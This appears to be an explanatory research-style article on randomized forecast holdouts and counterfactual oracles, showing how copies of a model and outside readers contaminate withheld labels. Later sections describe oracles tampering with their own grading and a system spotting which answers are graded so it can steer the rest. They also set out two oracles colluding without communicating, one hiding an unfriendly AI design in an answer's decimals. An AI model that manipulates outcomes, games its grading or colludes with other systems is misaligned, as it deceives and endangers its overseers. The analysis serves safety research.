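# Interference in randomized forecast holdouts: how copies of a model and outside readers contaminate withheld outcomes

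## Why some forecasts are withheld at random, and what that assumes

A randomized forecast holdout is a method for training and grading a predictor, a system whose operators score its forecasts against what happens. The operators pick a random share of the questions the predictor receives, record its forecasts on them and show those forecasts to nobody. After the events have happened, they score or retrain the predictor on the withheld questions only. The method exists because some forecasts change the events they describe, so a predictor can improve its score by changing those events. Statisticians have proposed it for medical risk scores, and AI researchers for question-answering systems.

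The method assumes that withholding the forecast on a question keeps the predictor from influencing that question's outcome. This assumption can fail when other copies of the same system answer the question, when someone asks it again, or when people who read released forecasts act on related events.

### How scoring on outcomes rewards influence

Suppose a widely followed predictor publishes a 95 percent chance that a retailer's shares will fall 10 percent by the end of the month. Shareholders read this and sell, and the price drops. The forecast was accurate, but it helped cause the drop. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the opposite case, in which a predicted rise in a stock comes true because investors bid up the price. Such forecasts are self-fulfilling. Others are self-defeating, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and so sends drivers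 onto it.

Suppose the shares have a 30 percent chance of falling if the predictor publishes nothing. A published forecast of 30 percent alarms nobody and leaves the chance at 30 percent, while a published forecast of 95 percent starts a sell-off that raises the chance to 95 percent. Either forecast is correct once it is public. The operators grade by squared error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the shares fall, 0 if they do not). The forecast of 30 percent has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecast of 95 percent has an expected error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a quarter as much, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than a doubtful one. This matters even if the predictor has no plan to move the market, because training to lower the average error favours whatever answers lower it. A predictor with freedom over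 its wording has more ways to lower its error, a risk that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes for systems built to give the answer most likely to come true.

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that changed the outcome it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on elections, showed that a public prediction can still come true after everyone has read it, provided that the outcome responds to the prediction without jumps. If the forecast is plotted along the bottom of a square and the resulting outcome up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet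 the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The proof does not establish how many such points there are. When there are several, "choosing among them is an act", as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) puts it. The share example has at least two, at 30 and 95 percent.

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, which gave it the name performative prediction: prediction that changes the distribution of the thing predicted. The recent survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, offers the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default and thereby makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model θ into two parts. Write $D(\phi)$ for the distribution of outcomes while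 the current model φ is in use, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution after θ replaces it. Then

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

The first term measures how well θ predicts the world as it stood, and improvement in this term is called learning. The bracketed term measures what θ gains or loses by shifting the world, which is called steering. In the share example, let φ be the predictor that publishes 30 percent and θ the one that publishes 95. Judged against the market as it stood, θ is a poor forecaster, with an expected error of 0.6325. Steering reduces that error by 0.585, to 0.0475.

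### How a holdout removes the reward

A withheld forecast cannot start a sell-off. If the predictor answers 95 percent on a withheld question, the fall still has its 30 percent chance, and the expected error is 0.6325, against 0.21 for an answer of 30 percent. A predictor that learns only from withheld questions therefore scores best by answering 30 percent. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the general point that if the reward comes from a world in which no one reads the answer, the state of the actual world, where people do read it, does not affect the reward, so there is no incentive to influence it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the random event that hides an answer and triggers the scoring an erasure event.

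In medicine the distortion usually runs the other way, because doctors act on a risk score to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Clinicians prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and some of those women stay well as a result. A model refitted to these outcomes learns that their risk factors are fairly harmless, so the next version of the score underestimates the risk of similar women. A score can also mislead doctors while remaining accurate after publication. The paper imagines a heart patient whose risk is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent treated, and whose doctor treats in proportion to the score. A score of 30 percent can prompt just enough treatment to reduce the risk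 to 30 percent, so the score can keep appearing correct indefinitely, even though the doctor needed to know that the untreated risk was 50 percent.

Their remedy is to leave some patients without a score, treat them as good practice would without one, and refit the model to those patients alone. These patients have to be chosen at random before scores are given out. Patients who received a score and then went untreated can't be used instead, because the score influenced the decision not to treat them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) warns that volunteers would make an unrepresentative sample. Patients in the holdout go without a useful score, so its size is a compromise. Under simplifying assumptions, including true risks that drift over time, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen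 holdout, the extra loss from imperfect scores can grow as slowly as the population to the power two-thirds. Keeping the old score, or refitting it to everyone, makes that loss grow at least in proportion to the population.

### The outcome collected and the outcome wanted

Statisticians describe experiments like this with potential outcomes. For questions $i = 1, \dots, n$, let $Z_i = 1$ if the operators release the forecast on question $i$, and $Z_i = 0$ if they withhold it. The vector $\mathbf{Z} = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ lists every decision in the experiment, and $Y_i(\mathbf{Z})$ is how question $i$ would turn out under that list. Each question has a separate potential outcome for every possible list, but the operators see only the one for the list they drew. With ten questions, there are already 1,024 lists. *Interference and Spillover Effects*, a textbook chapter, concludes that the data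 identify nothing without some further restriction.

For a withheld question the operators record

$$Y_i(0, \mathbf{Z}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{Z}_{-i}$ stands for the decisions on all the other questions, as they happened to fall. What they want is the clean outcome,

$$Y_i(0, 0, \dots, 0),$$

which is how question $i$ would have turned out if the predictor had released no forecast on it or on anything related to it. The gap between the two is the contamination of the label. Nobody can observe it for a single question, since the experiment runs only once.

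The no-interference assumption sets the gap to zero. It holds that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, so $Y_i(\mathbf{Z})$ reduces to $Y_i(Z_i)$, and the recorded outcome of a withheld question equals its clean outcome whatever the operators did elsewhere. Violations of the assumption are called interference or spillover. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) credits the assumption to Cox's *Planning of experiments* (1958) and its usual form to Rubin's *Comment on Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data* (1980), where it became one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The other half requires each treatment to come in a single version. Forecasts fit that half poorly too, since a number given in one private conversation and the same number printed on a front page both count as "released".

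In many experiments the assumption is harmless. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of infant feeding, where breastfeeding one baby does not normally affect another's weight, although in cramped quarters babies who were not breastfed may catch infections and pass them on. A holdout also does not need the full assumption, because released questions may affect one another as long as they do not affect the withheld ones.

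When operators release most forecasts, a withheld question is rarely isolated from released forecasts on related questions. Suppose a withheld question has three related questions, and the operators release each forecast independently with probability 0.95. The chance that all three related forecasts are also withheld is 0.05 cubed, or one in 8,000. With a release rate of one half, it is one in eight. Small holdouts deprive users of the fewest forecasts, but their outcomes are also the most likely to be exposed to the predictor's other forecasts.

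### Measuring influence and avoiding it

Operators may withhold forecasts at random for two purposes. One is to measure the effect of releasing a forecast, by comparing released questions with withheld ones, as in a clinical trial. The other is to get training labels that the predictor did not influence, which come from the withheld questions alone. Chislett and colleagues draw this distinction for medical scores and argue mainly for the second purpose. Without interference, the same random holdout serves both purposes, but interference damages each differently.

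A simulation in *Interference and Spillover Effects* shows that a randomized comparison can accurately estimate the effect of a unit's own treatment even when the untreated units are contaminated. About 4,000 units sit on a random network with an average of six neighbours each, and a coin flip decides which units are treated. From a baseline of 0.5, treatment raises a unit's own outcome by 1, and having at least one treated neighbour raises it by 1.5. The average difference between treated and untreated units is 1.002, which is very close to the effect of a unit's own treatment but well short of the 2.5 difference between treating everyone and treating no one. The untreated units don't provide clean labels, because about 95 percent of them have a treated neighbour. Their average outcome is about 1.9, compared with 0.5 if no one were treated.

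Sävje and colleagues show that ordinary estimators still converge on the average effect of a unit's own treatment, even when nobody knows who affects whom, as long as the amount of interference grows slowly enough with the size of the experiment. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) stresses that the value of this effect depends on the assignment probabilities over which one averages, which for forecasts means the release rate. Sävje and colleagues also report that, under similar conditions, no consistent estimator exists for the contrast between treating everyone and treating no one, which has the clean outcome as one of its two terms.

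Finding no difference between released and withheld questions therefore proves little about whether the withheld labels are free of the predictor's influence. If every forecast withheld in one conversation reaches the public through another, released and withheld questions will turn out alike, and the measured effect of release will be zero. An operator might conclude that the predictor has no influence, even though every label in the holdout carries that influence in full.

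### Three meanings of "withheld"

A forecast on the retailer's shares can be withheld by one running instance of the predictor, by every copy of the model, or by all forecasters, including bank analysts, newspapers and rival models. Copies of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that define it once trained. A system that hides an answer in one conversation withholds the forecast only from that instance's output, but a clean outcome requires every copy with those weights to withhold it.

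Silencing every forecaster would be impractical and would also give the wrong target. Training adjusts only the predictor's weights, so only the influence of those weights on the outcome can be rewarded with a better score. An analyst's gloomy note about the retailer is part of the world, and a good predictor of share prices should anticipate it. Medical holdouts follow the same logic. Chislett and colleagues want to estimate the risk under typical practice without the risk score, and typical practice includes doctors making their own forecasts. It is harder to separate the predictor's influence from the rest of the world when another system has learned from the predictor's output or reasons much as it does.

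Even an uncontaminated label only shows what happens when nobody reads the forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* includes the objection that this condition no longer holds once someone has read the forecast. This is acceptable for the pre-eclampsia score, because the clinician wants to know the untreated risk when deciding on treatment. It is not enough for an investor who wants to know what the price will be after the forecast comes out.

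### How influence reaches a withheld question

The simplest way for a withheld forecast to reach the market is through another copy of the model. A popular model runs as many instances at once, and several people may ask it about the same shares on the same day. If the operators randomize each conversation separately and withhold 5 percent of answers, the chance that three people all get no forecast is one in 8,000. The log can therefore record a forecast as withheld even though another copy has given it to the market.

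A single user can produce the same result by asking again, perhaps in different words, after receiving no answer. The second flip releases the forecast 95 times in 100. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against putting a question to a second system after an erasure.

Using one coin flip for every copy and repeat of a question would prevent contamination between them if the operators could always recognise two wordings as the same question. It would not prevent contamination by outside readers, the people or systems that see a released forecast and act in a way that affects a withheld question. For example, a fund manager who reads a bleak forecast for one clothing chain may sell her shares in every retailer, including those whose forecasts were withheld. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a clinical version, in which doctors learn how a risk score behaves and apply that knowledge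 to patients without scores. They do not consider this serious, because a lasting change in doctors' habits can count as ordinary drift in the risk that the model is supposed to track. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe current practice, but not if the aim is to stop a predictor from benefiting from its own influence, because the scores caused the change in habits. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also suggest cluster randomization, which here means assigning some doctors only to patients with scores and others only to patients without. This works if what the doctors learned wears off before the next round.

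A released forecast can also change the outcome of a related question whose forecast was withheld, even if no reader acts on the withheld question. For example, a forecast that a lender will fail may cause depositors to leave and the lender to collapse, and its losses may then spread to a second bank whose forecast the operators had withheld. Splitting up the readers would not prevent this. The operators would have to assign both banks to the same arm, which requires knowing beforehand that the two are connected. In studies of interference, a unit's exposure is a summary of all the releases that could affect it, and the hard part is listing them.

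### Which forecasts are at risk

Publishing a forecast of tomorrow's rain does not affect whether it rains. For such a question, $Y_i(\mathbf{Z})$ has the same value for every $\mathbf{Z}$, so the outcome cannot be contaminated and the operators may as well score every forecast without a holdout. Morgenstern distinguished natural events from social ones on this basis. The same topic can include both, since a forecast of rain does not change the rain but changes how many people go to the beach.

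Forecasts can affect share prices, elections and the fortunes of companies. Simon studied voters who join the predicted winner and voters who rally to the predicted loser, and a firm's suppliers and lenders may treat it differently once they have read that it is in trouble. Operators need a holdout only where readers respond to forecasts, but those responses can also break the holdout's assumption that publishing one forecast does not affect outcomes whose forecasts are withheld. Readers who would sell a retailer's shares on a forecast about the retailer would probably also sell them on a forecast about its largest supplier. The assumption is more plausible for pre-eclampsia, because aspirin taken by one woman does nothing for another woman's pregnancy, and the main link between them is a doctor who sees both.

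## A question-answering system that learns only from unread answers, and what a second copy does to it

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their holdout for a far more dangerous predictor than a model of share prices. Their predictor is an oracle, the AI safety term for an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would persuade its keepers to release it, and that release brings the highest reward available. Under those assumptions, an oracle that maximises its reward will give such an answer. They chose harsh assumptions because a design that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones.

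Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is graded for accuracy on a small random share of its answers, which are the only ones hidden from readers. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating people. Shutting the oracle down after every answer and letting nobody read any of them would also be safe, but it would remove the reward for accuracy.

### The erasure event

The oracle first commits to an answer. A random draw then triggers an erasure event with a small probability. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. A reader's reaction can't raise the reward in either case.

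Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. Let $E$ be the erasure event, and let $I_E$ equal 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. Squared error with its sign reversed, $-(F-o)^2$, is one such rule. Whenever people read the answer, $I_E$ is zero, so those cases contribute nothing to the reward whatever the oracle wrote. Only the erased cases count, and the best answer is

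$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E).$$

The design also requires this value to be independent of the answer. After an erasure nobody has seen $o$, so $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ for every possible answer. The oracle is therefore not rewarded for an answer that would persuade its reader to release it, because the persuasion works only if someone reads the answer.

The argument depends heavily on the automatic scoring system, which must resist manipulation and settle every question from a source fixed in advance. "Will this treatment work?" is a usable question only if, after an erasure, someone gives the treatment and measures the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow one erasure to cover several questions, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores, so people read either all of the answers or none.

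### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design in a small simulation of 26 companies, numbered 1 to 26, in which the oracle forecasts the profit of one company at a time. When an erasure occurs, company $i$ earns $26 - i$, so company 1 earns 25 and company 26 earns nothing. When people read the forecast, investors and customers respond to it. If $b$ is the profit the company would have earned without a forecast and $p$ is the forecast, the company then earns

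$$0.7\,b + 0.6\,p.$$

A company with a base profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

The oracle is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Its input is a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 marking the company and zeros everywhere else. The network learns only from erased episodes, so Armstrong and O'Rourke plot its errors against the number of erasures. The mean squared error falls to zero on erased forecasts but not on forecasts that the public read.

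Their rule implies the size of the remaining error, though they do not calculate it. A fully trained network forecasts the base profit $b$, but the company then earns $1.3b$, so the forecast is too low by $0.3b$. For company 1, $b$ is 25 and the shortfall is 7.5. The squared error averaged over all 26 companies is about 19. The objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* is that an answer about the unread world describes the wrong world once someone has read it. Here, the resulting error is 30 percent of the base profit.

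Training on published forecasts would remove that shortfall. If the network keeps refitting to outcomes that its own forecasts have moved, it settles where forecast and profit are equal, at $p = 0.7b + 0.6p$, or $p = 1.75b$. The company with a base profit of 6 would receive a forecast of 10.5 and earn 10.5. The forecast would be accurate, but 75 percent higher than what the company earns on its own. The erasures keep the network from settling at that value. The simulation could not reveal interference because it contained only one oracle and an erased forecast had no other way to reach the public.

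### The same design as supervised learning

Armstrong and O'Rourke described an agent that pursues rewards, but the design also works without a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed this for a plain sequence predictor in answer to a question from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Later that year, Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design as supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that come with the correct answer, called the label. In Dai's description, an erasure means that the random draw has picked the current episode as a training example. Training continues while the system is in use, so that it can adjust as the world changes.

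The operators must produce each label "without causal influence from the Oracle". Dai wants them to lock the oracle's output in a protected system until they compare it with the label. People and other systems may see the question while they produce the label, but not the oracle's answer. Ordinary supervised learning usually takes this independence for granted, because a classifier's output doesn't change what a photograph shows.

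In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Tom Everitt and colleagues represent the requirement that the system learn only from unread answers with a diagram containing two versions of the world, one where the answer is read and one where it is not. A second copy of the oracle would add a causal path missing from the diagram, because the copy's answer can affect the world where the original's answer stays hidden.

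The idea of choosing training cases at random goes back to Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which starts from two familiar weaknesses of a system trained once and then deployed. Its training data goes out of date, and it can learn accidental patterns that do not hold in use. Christiano proposed labeling a random fraction of the live cases, choosing each one only after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict the choice, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the rest. He thought the full precaution excessive for most purposes and would have been surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographic random numbers for it.

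Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the scheme for a system that trades assets or operates machinery. Before each decision, the system flips a coin that comes up heads, say, once in 100,000 times. On heads, it consults a human, who may take hours to reply. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. The Future of Life Institute's grant page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a recommended $50,000 for Christiano to study the approach at Berkeley.

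Christiano's labels are human judgements, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's are events in the world, and random selection guarantees less for events. It ensures that the training questions resemble the other questions, but not that their outcomes do. In the simulation, the same companies appear in both groups, and with a well-trained network they earn 30 percent more when the public sees the forecast. Human advice avoids this problem as long as the human would give the same advice either way. Random selection also does not keep the oracle's influence out of the label, which depends entirely on how well the operators isolate the answer.

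The researcher Alex Turner questioned that isolation in the comments under Dai's post. He pointed out that a physical system does the grading, and that the oracle's predictions can affect that system. Dai at first thought the risk was small if the answer sat in a memory buffer and a simple formula compared it with the label. He then realized that a trained system that tries to make its answer and the label match could do so by changing the label. He concluded that the operators need a system that behaves as if it had no influence on the label even when it has some, and he doubted that training would naturally produce one. Turner and Dai were discussing an oracle that tampers with its own grading, but a second copy can contaminate the label without any tampering.

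### Two oracles and two random draws

Suppose an erasure hides oracle A's answer and the users turn to oracle B. Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation makes clear why they warned against this. The users want $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_A, E_B)$, the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. The training of oracle A leads it to give $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_A)$ instead. If oracle B has its own erasures with probability $e$, independent of A's, then

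$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_A) = e\,\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_A, E_B) + (1-e)\,\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_A, \text{not } E_B).$$

With $e = 0.05$, the world in which people have read oracle B's answer makes up 95 percent of the average. Koen Holtman repeats the warning in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* for a design that puts the erasures into the oracle's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. If those people routinely consult another oracle when the screen is blank, the answers become hard to interpret.

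A rule against asking again assumes that one group controls all the questions. A commenter under Dai's post described how the same problem can arise when nobody breaks the rule. Several groups each build a counterfactual oracle with its own random number generator. When the draw hides one group's forecast, the other groups' forecasts are usually public and affect the outcome, which then becomes a training label for the first group's oracle. The roles change from question to question, so the oracles learn from one another's released answers. The commenter thought they would eventually make the manipulative predictions that each group's erasures were meant to prevent.

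Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example. The commenter admitted to not having much of a model and offered the stock market, where an oracle that everyone believes can cause a collapse by predicting it. Several groups might independently build such oracles to predict the market. The example does not show where two oracles would end up if each learned from the other, or how far that would be from the clean outcome.

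*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes a version of this problem that does not depend on training. Two AI companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but it expects people to read the other company's. Each therefore predicts a world that has already reacted to the other's forecast. The two oracles can settle only on fixed points, meaning forecasts that come true once people have read them.

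The companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation can illustrate this reasoning, although neither they nor Rubi and Johannes applied it to them. For a base profit of 6, a lone oracle answers 6. An oracle that predicts a rival will publish 6 answers 7.8, and one that predicts a rival will publish 7.8 answers 8.88. Further rounds approach 10.5, the same value that training on published forecasts would have reached. Rubi and Johannes observe that removing one oracle from a large collection changes the world very little, so hiding its answer leaves most of the oracles' influence in place. They call for a counterfactual in which oracles do not and cannot exist, and say that nobody knows how to train for it.

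Their scenario requires oracles that can reason about each other, while the commenter's requires only that other forecasts have changed the labels, so it applies to a network as simple as the one with 128 hidden units.

### How far the labels drift

Armstrong and O'Rourke did not simulate a second copy, but their profit rule is simple enough to work out the result by hand. Suppose a copy releases the same forecast $p$ on a share $c$ of the held-out questions, and the public responds as it does in the simulation. The remaining share, $1 - c$, keep their base profit $b$. The average label for a company is then

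$$(1-c)\,b + c\,(0.7b + 0.6p).$$

The operators fit the network to these labels, the copies publish the new forecast, and the next set of labels reflects it. The process stops when the forecast equals the average label:

$$p = b\,\frac{1 - 0.3c}{1 - 0.6c}.$$

For a company with a base profit of 10 and $c = 0.5$, the forecast starts at 10 and the first contaminated labels average 11.5. Refitting raises the forecast to 11.5, and the next labels average 11.95, then about 12.09. The forecast settles at 12.14. The first labels were only 1.5 too high, so about a third of the final error comes from the feedback. The table gives the settled forecast for other values of $c$, along with the company's profit when the public reads that forecast.

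| Share $c$ of held-out questions on which a copy releases the forecast | Settled forecast (base profit 10) | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.95 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

A small leak does little harm here. At $c = 0.1$ the forecast is 3 percent too high, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. The error grows faster than the leak, reaching 21 percent at $c = 0.5$ and 75 percent at $c = 1$, where the holdout has no effect. These percentages depend on the rule's coefficient of 0.6. If a rise of 1 in the forecast added more than 1 to the profit, then at $c = 1$ repeated fitting would raise the forecast without limit.

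The last two columns of the table converge as the contamination gets worse. An operator who checks the accuracy of published forecasts would see it improve steadily from $c = 0$ to $c = 1$ and might attribute this to good training. In this simulation, a working holdout leaves a persistent error in published forecasts, so the disappearance of that error is a warning sign. The error on withheld forecasts isn't a reliable alarm either, because it is zero both when nothing leaks and when everything does.

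Giving the oracles different weights does not stop the drift. Suppose one developer's system forecasts $p_A$ and another's forecasts $p_B$. The first system's labels now depend on $p_B$, and the second's depend on $p_A$. If both developers keep refitting, both forecasts settle at the value in the table. The rival's forecast differs from an analyst's note because the rival system has trained on outcomes that the first developer's forecasts influenced, so part of what the first system learns from its rival reflects its own earlier forecasts.

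### One draw for every system

The share $c$ depends on how the operators make their draws. Suppose $K$ systems receive the same question and each withholds its forecast independently with probability $e$. When one system withholds its forecast, the question is clean only if the other $K-1$ withhold theirs too, which happens with probability $e^{K-1}$. With $e = 0.05$, this is 5 percent for two systems and 0.25 percent for three. These are calculated figures, and they assume that users put every question to every system.

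Under the profit rule, holdouts give very little protection when both systems receive the same questions. If two operators each withhold one forecast in twenty, $c = 0.95$, and the forecast for a company with a base profit of 10 settles at 16.6, compared with 17.5 without any holdout. If only one question in ten reaches both systems, $c$ falls to 0.095 and the forecast settles at about 10.3. It is therefore important to measure how often people put the same question to many copies of a real model.

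The operators could also compare their logs and discard every withheld question on which another system released a forecast. With two systems, this would leave one question in 400 with a clean label.

A shared random draw makes every withheld question clean. If all the systems withhold on the same questions, then $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the same event, and the quantity that oracle A learns, $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_A)$, is the one its users want. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule for several questions in one erasure event already works this way within a single system. With $e = 0.05$, a shared draw yields clean labels on one question in 20, but users can't get a forecast on those questions from any of the systems. With separate draws, users can usually get a forecast from another system, which is why most of the labels are not clean.

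To make the same draw, the operators need a common identifier for each question and a common seed, a number that fixes a random number generator's output. Each operator feeds the identifier and the seed into the same formula, which returns "release" or "withhold". Every operator must also take part.

The identifier is hard to arrange because it would have to cover every question whose answer helps reveal a hidden forecast. Operators may ask a hidden question again or, as Rubi and Johannes expect, break it into parts. Suppose the draw hides the chance that a retailer's shares will fall. A user can ask how likely the retailer is to miss its profit target, how likely a fall is if it misses, and how likely a fall is if it does not. If the answers are 50, 50 and 10 percent, the user can work out the hidden forecast of 30 percent without repeating the question.

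The seed has to stay hidden from the systems, because Christiano's guarantee fails once a system can tell in advance which of its answers count. Sharing the seed makes this harder, because the same question has to get the same result every time. If a forecast is withheld on Monday, anyone can infer that it will be withheld on Thursday too. A system that can search the web might find users complaining that no model will answer the question. It could then give accurate forecasts on the questions it can identify as graded and steer the outcomes of the rest.

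If nine operators share a draw and a tenth makes its own with $e = 0.05$, only 5 percent of the nine's withheld questions are clean, the same as for two unconnected systems. If the tenth withholds nothing, none of the nine's withheld questions are clean. The tenth operator has a commercial reason to stay out of the shared draw, since it would be the only source of forecasts on the questions the others refuse.

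### Fitting and selection

The effect of contaminated labels on a system also depends on how training uses them. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, treats each label as fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the forecast closer to it. The calculation with the companies assumes this kind of training. The labels shift in response to the forecast, so the forecast drifts until the two agree, but the method does not select for outcomes that are easy to predict. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, connects training that leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome with convergence to fixed points, and contrasts it with an oracle that maximises a scoring rule while its predictions influence the world.

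A selection process compares whole sets of weights by how well their forecasts scored and keeps the best. That score includes outcomes that copies of the weights brought about while in use. With the retailer's shares, fitting that starts at a forecast of 30 percent stays there, because the labels average 30 percent whether or not a copy has leaked the forecast. But suppose a developer deploys one version that forecasts 30 percent and later another that forecasts 95 percent, and compares their squared errors on withheld questions. The first version has an expected error of 0.21 on all the questions, while the second has 0.6325 on clean questions and 0.0475 on leaked ones. The second version therefore has the lower average error once copies leak more than 72 percent of the withheld questions. If two systems each withhold 5 percent separately and both run the version under test, 95 percent of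 the withheld questions leak, and the second version's average error is about 0.08.

Selection can do less damage than fitting. In the company example with $c = 0.5$, the forecast with the smallest average error is 11.0, which is closer to the base profit of 10 than the 12.1 that fitting settles on. The contaminated profits move with the forecast, so raising the forecast reduces the error on them only slowly, and the clean questions have more influence on the choice. Selection becomes dangerous when some forecasts make the world much easier to predict than others do, as the forecast of 95 percent does. Rubi and Johannes give the extreme case of an oracle that accounts for its own influence and picks whichever of several fixed points has the least uncertainty.

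The commenters under Dai's post discussed the same distinction for effects that carry over from one training episode to the next. Ofer imagined an algorithm that replaces a model's weights with random ones whenever the model fails and keeps them whenever it succeeds. After a long time, the weights that remain are those that also lead to success in future episodes, even though the algorithm responds only to the current one. Dai pointed out that gradient descent should work against such weights if they do worse in the current episode. Ofer then agreed that his argument does not apply to gradient descent, though he thought it still held for evolutionary algorithms. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising single-episode reward. For any suspect behaviour, he suggested asking whether the algorithm would be more likely to produce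 a system that has it. Another commenter warned that systems might optimise beyond the current episode even without selection, if such systems are simpler or easier for training to find.

Developers commonly train a model by gradient descent and then choose which version to release. If they choose by the accuracy of published forecasts, they can favour the version whose forecasts influenced events, even if every training label was clean.

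## Two such systems that help each other without communicating

The copies in the company example contaminated one another's labels without planning to. In 2019 Armstrong described a worse possibility, in which two counterfactual oracles deliberately corrupt each other's erased questions for mutual benefit, without communicating.

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when the draw erases its answer, so the effects of its answer when people do read it don't change its reward. Suppose the draw has erased oracle B's answer but not oracle A's. B will be scored, and A's public answer can change the outcome on which that score depends. On another question the roles are reversed. Each oracle can therefore raise the other's score when its own answer is public, and have its own score raised when its answer is erased.

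In Armstrong's extreme example of a favour, oracle A writes the design of an unfriendly AI, a powerful system whose goals conflict with human interests, into its answer, perhaps in the last decimal places, where it barely reduces accuracy. People read the answer and build the system, which then forces the quantity B had to forecast to match B's answer, without having to break into B's hardware. Armstrong and O'Rorke had already assumed that some answer could persuade an oracle's keepers to release the oracle, and this argument needs a similar assumption.

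### The two-oracle game

Armstrong gives each oracle two possible messages, an honest one, $x$, and a manipulative one, $y$. The two oracles have independent erasure events, each with probability $e = 0.05$ in the table.

| What the draws erase | Share of questions | What people read | Who earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 0.25% | Nothing | Both oracles, and honest messages earn the most |
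| Only A's answer | 4.75% | B's answer | Only A. If B's message was manipulative, A earns the most with its own manipulative message |
| Only B's answer | 4.75% | A's answer | Only B. If A's message was manipulative, B earns the most with its own manipulative message |
| Neither answer | 90.25% | Both answers | Neither oracle |

When the draw erases A's answer, people still read B's answer 95 times in 100. Writing $R$ for A's expected reward in those erased cases, A does better if both oracles manipulate than if both are honest when

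$$R(y_A \mid y_B \text{ read}) - R(x_A \mid x_B \text{ read}) > \frac{e}{1-e}\,\big[R(x_A \mid \text{nothing read}) - R(y_A \mid \text{nothing read})\big].$$

The left side is what A gains from B's favour, and the right side is what A loses when the draws erase both answers. Armstrong points out that $e/(1-e)$ is small when erasures are rare, so the condition typically holds.

He gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and an honest forecast scores 0.8 on average because events are uncertain. A manipulative message scores 1 if people have read the other oracle's manipulative message, and 0 otherwise. With $e = 0.05$, two honest oracles average 0.8 on their erased questions and two manipulative ones average 0.95. Honest forecasts score higher once the operators erase more than one answer in five. But frequent erasure is not a dependable defence.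 If the manipulative part sits in the last decimal places and lowers the score by only 0.01 when the other oracle's message is erased, manipulation still scores higher with 95 percent of answers erased.

If oracle A sends the manipulative message while B stays honest, A earns nothing on its erased questions. To benefit from manipulation, the two have to switch together without communicating.

### Choosing as if one's copies choose the same

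The reasoning that would let them switch together is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more points by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each.

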